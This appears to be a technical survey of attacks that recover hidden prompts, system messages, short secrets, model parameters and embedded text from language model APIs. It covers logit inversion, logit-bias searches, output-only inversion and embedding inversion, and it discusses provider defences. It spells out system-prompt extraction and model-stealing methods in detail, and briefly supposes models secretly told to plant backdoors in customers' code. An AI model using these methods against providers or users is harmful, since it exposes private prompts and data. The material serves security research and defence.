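On Llama 2 Chat, the basic inverse model recovered 17.0% of prompts exactly, and a version tuned for Llama 2 Chat recovered 23.4%, with a BLEU of 58 and a token F1 of 76. Morris and colleagues also tried about 20 ways of asking Llama 2 Chat to reveal its prompt, and none produced an exact match. The base version of Llama 2 repeats text more readily, and the best wording recovered 36.5% of its prompts, compared with 26.6% for inversion.

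The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, 1.8 million of which came from a single source. On prompts from outside that collection, the tuned version's exact-match rate fell to 8.2% for programming requests and 6.6% for a set of conversations that Anthropic collected.

The inverse model was also much better at recovering a prompt's topic than the names of people in it. When Morris and colleagues put details from biographies into prompts for Llama 2 Chat, the inverse model recovered 76% to 84% of countries but fewer than 2% of surnames. In another test, it turned a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into the same question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, with the correct year for Salinger's book. Llama 2's probabilities had not favoured either title, so T5 had filled the gap with something plausible from its own knowledge, as the prior did with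 the generated faces.

### When the API returns only the top few

Few APIs return a probability for every token, so Morris and colleagues trained inverse models that received only the k highest probabilities, with all others set to the minimum. This smaller experiment used a million training examples of at most 16 tokens each, so the scores are lower than in the main test.

| Probabilities available | BLEU | Token F1 |
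|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The inverse model scored the same with ten probabilities as with one, so it had probably learned to ignore them and return a generic prompt. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but keeping only their probabilities still lowered BLEU by 44%.

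An API that returns 20 log probabilities would be near the top of this table, where the attack barely works. But the table covers only the first token of the response. It also measures only how much information this inverse model could use, and the probabilities may contain more.

### Why D + 1 log probabilities are enough

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues found that most of the 32,000 probabilities are redundant. Their attack is called PILS, short for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences".

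Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and D the length of the hidden state h. For Llama 2 at this size, V is 32,000 and D is 4,096. Each token i has its own fixed list of D weights, wᵢ, and its logit is the weighted sum wᵢ · h. As in the toy model from the first section, subtracting the log probability of one reference token r leaves the difference between two logits:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

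Every such difference is a weighted sum of the same D unknown numbers, so the full list of differences can vary in only D independent directions, however large the vocabulary. D differences are enough to determine h, provided none can be calculated from the others. Getting them takes D + 1 log probabilities, because one belongs to the reference token.

Suppose the toy model's hidden state is its two inputs, (2, 1), and its logits are h₁, h₂ and 0. Suppose it also has two more tokens, with logits h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The five log probabilities are then −1.52, −2.52, −3.52, −2.52 and −0.52. The first three are enough to recover the hidden state, as before. The hidden state determines that the fourth is 1 above the third and the fifth is 3 above the third, so seeing them would add no information.

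The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because the D differences are a fixed mixture of the numbers in h, and an inverse model can learn to use that mixture directly. Some tokens have nearly interchangeable weights, so Nazir and colleagues used a random set of D + 100 tokens to be safe.

Apart from rounding, 10,000 log probabilities from Llama 2 determine the other 22,000, so the 10,000-token cutoff in the top-k table removes no information. BLEU fell anyway, probably because the top 10,000 tokens differ from prompt to prompt and the inverse model couldn't convert them into a common form. An attacker with Llama 2's weights could make that conversion by solving for the hidden state h. Only a limit below D + 1 is sure to withhold information about h, and the limits on commercial APIs are far below that.

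### Several steps instead of one

The shorter list also makes it practical to use more of the response. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary, but PILS would need only about 4,600 log probabilities per step. An attacker could therefore cover 21 steps for less than the cost of one full list. (Where an API doesn't return the required log probabilities, its other settings may let an attacker rebuild them.)

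Later steps help the attacker recover the prompt because the hidden state at each step is mainly used to predict the next token, and some details of the prompt don't matter until later in the response. When Nazir and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat the prompt "Tell me about a time you felt afraid", it replied that it had no emotions, including fear. The word "afraid" became recoverable when the response reached "fear", and "felt" became recoverable at "have", though the two words have no obvious connection. Each step gives the attacker another answer that depends on the hidden input, as each label did in the first section.

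The table compares attacks on Llama 2 Chat, using prompts from the collection Morris and colleagues built. It includes output2prompt, which relies only on the text of the responses.

| Attack | What the inverse model reads | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, basic | Probabilities, 1 step | 17.0% | 51.7 | 70.9 |
| Morris and colleagues, tuned | Probabilities, 1 step | 23.4% | 58.3 | 75.8 |
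| PILS | Log probabilities, 1 step | 24.3% | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| PILS | Log probabilities, 16 steps | 40.5% | 71.8 | 84.2 |
| PILS | Log probabilities, 64 steps | 51.1% | 79.4 | 88.9 |
| output2prompt | Text of 64 responses | 21.1% | 56.8 | 79.5 |

With one step, PILS did at least as well as the basic attack, which supports the claim that the shorter list loses no information. Most of the improvement came from the extra steps. The inverse model in the 64-step test had trained on only 32 steps but still benefited from the other 32.

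The gain was larger on programming requests from outside the training collection. An inverse model trained on 16 generation steps recovered 23.4% of these requests exactly when given 16 steps and 56.7% when given 32. On Anthropic's conversations, the best version of PILS reached only 13.0% exact recovery.

With 32 steps, PILS recovered 32.6% of the prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 45.4% for the older Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Meta's more thorough safety and instruction training caused the gap, but they also trained the Llama 3.1 inverse model for half as long, which could explain part of it.

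### Recovery from text alone

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, a method for APIs that return no probabilities. The attacker collects 64 responses to the same hidden prompt, with the model set to vary its wording. An inverse model built on T5 encodes each response separately, then generates the prompt from all the encodings together. Encoding the responses separately makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of responses rather than the square of that number.

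Its exact match rate of 21.1% falls between the two one-step results from Morris and colleagues, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three. Morris and colleagues had also tried an inverse model that read a single text response, and it recovered no prompts exactly. One response contains less information than the probabilities that produced it, but 64 responses of up to 64 tokens each cover thousands of steps. Increasing the number of responses from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point.

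Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained on 30,000 prompts, while the other attacks used more than two million. But they collected 64 responses to each prompt, so they still made about 1.9 million queries.

The text-based attack, output2prompt, also transferred better to other models. Nazir and colleagues took inverse models trained on Llama 2 Chat and used them, without retraining, on Mistral 7B Instruct. The token F1 was 61.0 for output2prompt and 37.7 for the 16-step version of PILS. To make PILS work, they had to use the tokens that the two vocabularies share to find a Llama hidden state that would produce similar log probabilities. They suggest that PILS learns quirks of the model it was trained on, whereas an inverse model trained on text has to learn more general clues. So PILS is the stronger attack if the attacker can train on the target model, but output2prompt is better otherwise.

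### System messages

System messages, which companies have more reason to hide than ordinary prompts, proved much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on two public collections, one of role-playing instructions and one of instructions from apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. Without further training, PILS had a BLEU score of 7.7 on the first and 10.8 on the second. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the GPT Store score to 16.4, still far below the 79.4 for ordinary prompts.

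They attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from revealing system messages. Results for output2prompt suggest that at least part of the difficulty comes from system messages unlike those the inverse model was trained on. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov had GPT-3.5 write system messages for 26,000 apps and trained an inverse model on most of them. It reached a token F1 of 73.8 on new messages from the same source but only 37.6 on real ones from the GPT Store. GPT-3.5 was the model under attack in both tests, so its training against revealing system messages can't explain the difference. The real test set contained just 29 messages, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling chance.

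An attacker who wants to copy an app may not need the exact wording of its prompt, only instructions that make a model behave in the same way. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used GPT-4o to judge whether each recovered message would probably produce similar outputs to the original, and the answer was yes for 65.5% of the real ones. These judgements, which the researchers describe as noisy, are weaker evidence than running both messages and comparing the results.

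### One response and a model that reads backwards

A newer text-only attack needs a single response. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained an inverse model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. PTP stands for "previous-token prediction", and the attack has four steps:

1. Give the target model each token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 in all, and let it continue from there to a length of 256 tokens.
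2. Reverse the order of the tokens in every sequence and train a new language model on the results, starting from random parameters.
3. Train it a little more on 400 real prompts and the target's responses, also reversed.
4. Give it a reversed response. It continues into the prompt, which comes out backwards.

The target was the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with less than a tenth of the parameters of the Llama 2 models above. On 100 prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, PTP scored 64.8 for exact match and output2prompt scored 25.4.

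These "exact" scores are probably the share of tokens in the right position. They can't be the percentage of prompts recovered exactly, because each such prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than that percentage, yet PTP's F1 in the paper is 63.6. The scores therefore can't be compared with the 51.1% for PILS.

BLEU is a safer basis for comparison, and on it PTP scored 63.1 to output2prompt's 40.6. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, output2prompt was slightly ahead, by 69.9 to 67.0. The measures may disagree because PTP recovered many prompts almost perfectly and missed others by a wide margin. PTP also did much worse on Llama 2 Chat, with a BLEU of 17, which Suhail and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the two models' vocabularies and designs.

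PTP weakens the case for withholding probabilities, because an attacker can learn a lot from one ordinary response that the API has to return anyway. Limiting repeated queries to the same prompt would not help for the same reason. But probabilities can still help the attacker. On Llama 2 Chat, with the same collection of prompts, the attacker recovered 51.1% of prompts exactly with log probabilities and 21.1% with text. Suhail and colleagues did not run PILS on their Qwen model, so their results don't show whether that gap has closed. Withholding log probabilities still makes exact recovery harder, but it can't keep the gist of a prompt secret.

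### Short secrets in unrelated answers

The attacks so far work best when the response is on the same topic as the prompt. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested a response on a different topic. They put a four-digit PIN in the system message of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers.

The attacker sees only the numbers but has a copy of the model and knows the rest of the prompt. They put a candidate PIN s into the prompt, then use the copy to calculate how likely the observed answer y was:

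score(s) = (log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_T)) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each probability depends on the candidate prompt and the tokens before it. The attacker adds up each candidate's scores over several answers and picks the PIN with the highest total. The same method recovered a patient's genotype from a warfarin dose, where there were only a handful of candidates instead of up to 10,000.

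Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every answer that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. They identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 of the remaining answers, and the correct PIN was among the top five candidates for 36. Hiding an API's log probabilities doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker computes them on a copy of the same model. Scoring the answers with a different model worked much less well. The attack also requires answers that can vary enough. When the model chose numbers from 1 to 10, the attacker did no better than chance at telling which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt.

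Some commercial models leak short secrets even to attackers who have no copy of the model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on eight models using only the text they generated. For four-digit secrets, the best attack recovered 82% exactly from Claude Opus and 44% from Gemini Pro, but did no better than chance on GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. These are the best results from 18 ways of phrasing the request, so a typical conversation would leak far less. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

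### Prompt recovery as a check on providers

Some of these researchers think prompt recovery is useful as well as dangerous. Morris and colleagues argue that hidden prompts make language models harder to scrutinise and regulate. *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (2025), a short summary by Nazir and colleagues of their work, gives the example of a provider that secretly instructs its model to put subtle bugs or backdoors into customers' code. Tools that expose such instructions would help hold the provider to account.

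The argument is reasonable for instructions a company applies to its customers, but it doesn't extend to a patient's records or a user's private messages, which the same tools might recover. The attacks are also least reliable on system messages, which an auditor would be using them to recover, and a plausible but wrong reconstruction could lead to a false accusation. If the API lets customers set their own system message, the auditor can test a reconstruction by submitting it and comparing the log probabilities with those from the original. A provider that withholds log probabilities to protect its prompts also prevents this check.

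A hidden instruction may apply only in certain cases. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a system message that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the historian's instructions from the model's text output. A provider that wanted to sabotage particular customers could hide its instruction this way. The log probabilities might still contain information about the unused instruction, since they depend on the whole prompt, but no one has tried PILS or the one-step attack on such a prompt.

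## Withheld probabilities rebuilt through a language model API

PILS needs about 4,600 log probabilities from each step of GPT-3.5 Turbo's response, but commercial APIs return at most 20. An attacker can work out the rest by changing a setting that the API lets customers adjust.

That setting is logit bias, a number the user adds to a token's logit before the model picks its next token. OpenAI's API reference allows values from −100 to 100. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, and 100 forces the model to choose it. Developers use logit bias to block unwanted words or to keep an answer within a fixed set of options.

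### The smallest bias that wins

Suppose the attacker sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Its top choice is "The", and the logit of "violin" is 9.37 lower. If the attacker adds a bias of 9 to the logit of "violin", the model still picks "The", but a bias of 9.5 makes it pick "violin". The smallest bias that makes the model pick a token is therefore the gap between that token's logit and the top token's.

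Morris and colleagues proposed finding that gap by binary search. An attacker who assumes it lies between 0 and 32 first gives "violin" a bias of 16, and the model picks it. With a bias of 8, the model picks another token. The attacker then tries 12, 10 and 9, halving the remaining range each time. The attacker only needs to see which token the model picked, so the API never has to return a number.

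If b is the smallest winning bias for token i, then

log pᵢ = log p_top − b

Some APIs return log p_top, the log probability of the most likely token. If an API doesn't, the attacker can calculate it after finding the gap between the top token's log probability and every other token's, because the probabilities add up to 1. PILS doesn't need log p_top, since it uses only differences between log probabilities.

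Twelve queries narrow a range of 32 to 0.008, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 12 queries per token. Covering all 100,277 tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary would take about 1.2 million queries, or 33 hours at ten queries a second. Because the outputs have low dimension, 4,600 tokens are enough, which reduces the total to about 55,000 queries, or about an hour and a half at the same rate. These totals are for a single step of the response.

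The attacker could instead set the temperature to 1 and count how often each token appears, but a token with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in a million samples. When Morris and colleagues simulated both methods on a local copy of Llama 2, the search extracted useful logits with fewer queries. The difference matters for prompt recovery because much of the information about a prompt is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

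The search works on a hidden prompt only if the attacker can set the bias on requests that include that prompt. An ordinary chat app accepts only text, so its users can't run the attack. A service is exposed if it adds its own instructions to customers' API requests and passes on their other settings.

### Fewer queries per token

An attacker who can see some log probabilities doesn't need to search. Suppose the API returns the top five log probabilities and the attacker adds a bias of 20 to the logit of "violin". That puts it 10.63 above the logit of "The", so the two returned log probabilities differ by 10.63. Subtracting 10.63 from 20 gives the original gap, 9.37.

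One query can do this for four tokens at once, with "The" in the fifth place for comparison. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports how many queries per token this method needs, and how many several other methods need on more restricted APIs. The last column shows the totals for 4,600 tokens at those rates.

| API returns | Tokens biased per query | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Queries for 4,600 logits |
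|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 log probabilities | 4 | 0.25 | 23.0 | 1,150 |
| Top log probability | 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 4,600 |
| Chosen token only | 1 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 46,000 |
| Chosen token only | Up to 300 | 3.7 | 18.0 | 17,000 |

The second row covers an API that allows only a bias of −1. Lowering one token's logit by 1 cuts its weight by 63%, which slightly raises the probability of every other token. If the token had a probability of 0.01, the top token's log probability rises by 0.0063, and the attacker can calculate the token's probability from that rise. For very unlikely tokens, the rise is too small to measure well, so the estimate is imprecise.

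The last row improves on binary search by testing many tokens at once. When the model picks one of 300 biased tokens, the attacker learns that this token's biased logit is at least as high as all the others. That choice can reveal about 8 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the model chooses between only two tokens. Carlini and colleagues calculated that no method could save much more than one further query per logit.

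### The 2024 disclosures

In March 2024, two teams showed that full outputs also reveal facts about the model. This is model extraction, but it relies on the same low-dimensional structure as PILS.

In the five-token toy model from the previous section, the hidden state has two numbers, and the attacker subtracts the third logit from each of the other four. A prompt with hidden state (1, 0) gives the list (1, 0, 1, 1), and one with (0, 1) gives (0, 1, −1, 1). A third prompt, with hidden state (2, 1), gives (2, 1, 1, 3), which is twice the first list plus the second. No matter how many prompts the attacker tries, only two of the lists are linearly independent, so the hidden state must have two dimensions.

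Carlini and colleagues did this with thousands of prompts on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that every size they found was correct.

| Model | Length of hidden state | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
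| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, they also recovered the weights of the last layer, which turns the hidden state into logits. They could recover these only up to an unknown mixing of the hidden state's dimensions, because earlier layers could undo any such mixing without changing the output. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

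Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an independent estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They guessed that the true length was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. The 4,600 in the PILS calculation is therefore cautious. If the guess is right, the search would take about 49,000 queries per step instead of 55,000.

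OpenAI's API made the measurement harder because it didn't always return the same output for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues modelled the API as choosing at random among a few slightly different outputs, perhaps from copies of the model on different hardware. They left the top two tokens unbiased in every query and used the difference between those tokens' log probabilities to tell which output they were seeing.

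An attacker can also rebuild a full output from part of one. The attacker first collects as many independent full outputs as the hidden state has dimensions. Every later output is a combination of these, so about 4,096 of its values determine the rest. At five log probabilities per query, collecting those values takes about 800 queries, while collecting the full output takes at least 20,000. The first stage is expensive, but one person could do it and publish the collected outputs for others to use.

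The paper underestimates how many queries it takes to recover one full output without log probabilities. Its figure of 800,000, for a precision of one in a million, comes from using a base-10 logarithm. Binary search halves the range with each query, so the logarithm should be base 2. That would mean about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million in all.

Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of this access outweighed the harm to providers, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the outputs change but still fit the same low-dimensional space, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, the last layer has changed too. They tested part of this on saved versions of a small open model and could tell which version had produced a given output.

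### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing. OpenAI then stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities its API returns. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March 2024 and noted that the bias still influenced which token the model picked. Google also modified its API to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

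OpenAI's change rules out the methods in the first two rows of the query table but not the last two. By the table's figures, the most efficient attack now takes about 15 times as many queries. How well the change works also depends on what the API returns for a token that the bias forces into the answer. If it returned that token's original log probability, one query would be enough, without a search.

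Removing logit bias altogether would be safer. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but they and Carlini's team point out that it has legitimate uses. Carlini's team suggests replacing it with a list of banned tokens, since many developers only want to block words. The returned log probabilities would have to ignore the ban, or an attacker could ban the top 20 tokens and read the next 20.

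### What current APIs return

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, listed what the main APIs offered in April 2026. "Decoding settings" are controls such as temperature.

| API | Log probabilities per token | Decoding settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | Top 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Yes |

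The Gemini entry may already be out of date for some models. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that Google's cloud service had begun to reject requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1. One said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. The errors may have been temporary.

Whether OpenAI's API returns log probabilities depends on the model. According to its *Create chat completion* reference, newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may not accept every setting. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned log probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's guide to its GPT-6 models lists that option for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the rule still holds, only Terra could return log probabilities.

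OpenAI still offers logit bias. Its help page, current in December 2026, describes it for "supported Chat Completions models", with the same range of −100 to 100. The list by Liu, Evans and Xiong doesn't cover logit bias, so it doesn't show whether Google and Anthropic offer it.

Some models may accept logit bias but withhold log probabilities, the case binary search was designed for. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tried each setting on gpt-5-chat-latest and found that it accepted logit bias and temperature but not requests for log probabilities. Another user found that gpt-5-nano accepted only a temperature of 1.

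A fixed temperature of 1 makes the search take many more queries. At the bias where two tokens tie, the model picks each about half the time, so the attacker has to estimate that bias from repeated answers. Even if no other token ever appeared, estimating it with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 40,000 answers per token.

One version of OpenAI's API reference lists the bias as a whole number, although the accompanying text refers to values between −1 and 1. If the API accepted only whole numbers, a search on one token at a time could locate each gap only to within 1.

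### What a top-20 limit leaves open

If an attacker can't use logit bias, the tokens outside the top 20 stay hidden. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much uncertainty this leaves about a single answer by asking how far apart two sets of probabilities could be if both fit what the API returned. They measured this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of tokens.

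When the API returns log probabilities, two distributions that fit its response can normally differ by as much as the hidden probability mass, which is 1 minus the sum of the visible probabilities. For the hidden state (2, 1), the toy model's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.592 and 0.218, which leaves 0.190 for the other three. One distribution could give all of that to one hidden token and another could give it all to a different one, so the two would differ by 0.190.

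The uncertainty is greater if the API returns logits, because the attacker doesn't know what the hidden tokens add to the total. The visible logits are 3 and 2, so each hidden logit could be anything up to 2. If all three were 2, their share would be

3 × exp(2) / (exp(3) + exp(2) + 3 × exp(2)) = 0.447

Nie and colleagues measured the hidden mass and the uncertainty at 3,200 positions in text given to a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics. With the top 20 tokens visible, the hidden mass averaged 0.176, which is the relevant figure for APIs that return log probabilities. With only relative scores, the uncertainty averaged 0.908 for the top 20 tokens and 0.809 for the top 100. These larger figures allow for the possibility that all of the roughly 150,000 hidden tokens are as likely as the least likely visible one, which is far from how language models behave.

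An attacker who knows which public model the provider started from can narrow the range further. If fine-tuning raised each hidden token's logit by at most a known amount, that logit can be no higher than the public model's logit plus that amount. The attacker can't check this assumption for hidden tokens, and Nie and colleagues found that it failed after aggressive fine-tuning.

The total probability of the tokens an API withholds is a poor guide to the risk of prompt recovery. Morris and colleagues showed in their top-k experiment that tokens with very little combined probability can contain much of the evidence about a prompt.

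It is also a poor guide to whether someone can copy the model's abilities. Nie and colleagues trained student models to imitate the mathematics model, which solved 44.6% of a set of school problems, up from 4.0% before its mathematics training. Students that learned from top-k scores on similar problems gained 12% of that improvement, those that learned from full logits gained 56%, and those that learned from the model's written solutions gained 96%. Hiding scores therefore did little to protect the skill.

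### Memorised text and the number of probabilities

A language model can also reproduce passages from its training data word for word. Liu, Evans and Xiong measure this risk by the number of queries an attacker should expect to make before the model produces a protected passage.

The estimate depends on each token's rank, its place in the model's list from most to least likely. Suppose the next token of the passage has rank 30. An attacker who knows this can restrict the model to its top 30 tokens and raise the temperature until all 30 are about equally likely. The model then picks the right token about once in 30 tries, however small its original probability was.

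The estimate allows this trick only for tokens whose probabilities the API returns. For the others, it uses the model's ordinary probability. Take an invented passage of three tokens with ranks 1, 2 and 30 and probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.002:

| Probabilities returned | Chance per attempt | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.002 | 4,167 |
| Top 20 | 1 × 1/2 × 0.002 | 1,000 |
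| Top 100 | 1 × 1/2 × 1/30 | 60 |

Liu, Evans and Xiong applied the estimate to book passages and versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For the original model, 20% of the passages were extractable within about 4 billion expected queries. Further training, partly aimed at discouraging word-for-word copying, cut the share to 0.4%. Also limiting the API's probabilities cut it to 0.03%.

The last reduction is partly due to how the estimate is defined. An attacker who can set the temperature and the number of candidate tokens could try limiting the candidates to 30 without seeing any probabilities, so restricting those settings may matter as much as hiding the probabilities. Neither restriction protects a passage in which every token has rank 1, because the model reproduces it on the first attempt at temperature zero.

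### An offset revealed by rounding

Adding the same number, or common offset, to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the token that wins under a given bias. In exact arithmetic, logit bias can therefore reveal only the gaps between logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that a computer's rounding can also reveal the common offset.

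Computers store these numbers to a fixed count of significant digits, so they round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Similarly, a calculator that keeps four digits can store 9.903 but rounds 10.003 to 10.00.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 9 and 8 for one prompt, and 8.9 and 7.9 for another. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 1 to the first token's logit and 2.003 to the second's. For the first prompt, the results are 10 and 10.003, which the computer rounds to the same value. For the second prompt, they are 9.9 and 9.903, which remain different after rounding, so the second token has the higher logit. If the model settles ties in favour of the first token, the attacker can tell from the output token which pair of logits the model started with.

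Chen and Gong used this effect to build a search that recovers two logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the attacker knows roughly what range they fall in. The attacker can then compute all the other logits from one exact logit and the gaps. The search worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models. It also works only if the model computes the same logits every time, and Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not do this in 2024.

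The offset should add little to prompt recovery, because it depends on the hidden state, which the gaps normally already determine up to a fixed mixture. It is more useful for copying a model's last layer, which Chen and Gong did for a small model using only the tokens that model picked.

Their fix subtracts the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −1, so adding a bias can't distinguish them. In their tests, this removed every difference they had observed and didn't change which tokens the model picked.

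## Text recovered from embeddings and hidden states

PILS recovers prompts because log probabilities determine a language model's hidden state up to a fixed linear transformation. Some systems send such internal vectors directly to outsiders, and an attacker can then search for text that produces the same vector.

The most common example is an embedding, a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a model computes from a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so companies use embeddings to search their documents. They send each text to an embedding API, such as OpenAI's or Mistral's, and often store the results in a vector database that another company runs. That company receives only the embeddings, not the text, and returns the index of the closest match to a search query. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) write in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that embeddings can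 also leak from caches and from traffic between services.

In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first few layers of a language model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. The text stays on the device, but the server receives a separate vector for every token.

### Guess, embed, compare and correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced an attack on embeddings called Vec2Text. The attacker has one embedding and black-box access to the model that made it. The attack is a loop:

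1. An inverse model reads the target embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model.
3. The attacker compares the new embedding with the target by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
4. A second network reads the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. The attacker returns to step 2.

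In one example, the target was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess, with a similarity of 0.85, got his name right but his birth date and birthplace wrong. The fourth guess matched the sentence exactly.

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from embedding each guess and using the result to correct it. After 50 rounds, the attack recovered 52.0% of 32-token texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them. The first guess hardly matters, since the attack still recovered 50.0% exactly after 20 rounds when Morris and colleagues started from random tokens.

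The table gives results for 50 rounds, with several candidate texts kept at each round. GTR-base is an open embedding model, and ada-002 was OpenAI's main embedding model in 2023.

| Embedding model | Average length | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 97.3 | 99 |
| ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 83.4 | 96 |
| ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 55.0 | 84 |

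An embedding has the same number of entries regardless of the text's length, so longer texts are harder to recover exactly. From 81-token texts, the attack recovered most of the words but rarely the whole passage.

The attack on embeddings also recovered 89% of full names from 32-token extracts of hospital notes, and 26% of the extracts exactly. The notes contained invented names in place of the patients' real ones. The earlier attack on next-token probabilities had recovered fewer than 2% of surnames. The two attacks were tested on different texts, but the gap may also exist because a name helps to distinguish one document from another, which is what an embedding is for, while the next word seldom depends on a surname. Some errors would be hard to spot, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

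### Newer embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text on two current commercial models. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
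| Paraphrases of those instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These figures probably understate the risk. The attack made at most five rounds of corrections and kept one candidate at a time, and its models were trained for two passes over the data, compared with 100 passes in the original study. On GTR-base, it recovered 6% to 15% of texts, while the original attack recovered 92%. The high rate for health-related instructions may come from repeated openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so it doesn't show that medical records are easier to recover.

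### An attack without training for each model

Vec2Text needs a new pair of networks for every embedding model. Morris and colleagues trained the pair for GTR-base on five million passages. Embedding that many 70-token passages cost only $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices, but training took up to two days on four graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 60 hours on five processors for each commercial model.

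ZSinvert, the attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), avoids this step. An ordinary language model writes a text one token at a time. For each token, the attacker embeds every proposed continuation and keeps the 30 closest to the target embedding. The attacker then asks the model for a sentence similar to the best result and searches again. Finally, a correction model takes the candidates and predicts the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, in ten minutes, on reconstructions from one embedding model, and it also worked on three others.

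ZSinvert is less exact than Vec2Text. Its token F1 was between 50 and 60 on 32-token web passages, compared with 99 for Vec2Text on Wikipedia text. But it often recovers the facts in different words. For example, from a sentence about tree removal, it recovered the 45-foot tree and the $450 price.

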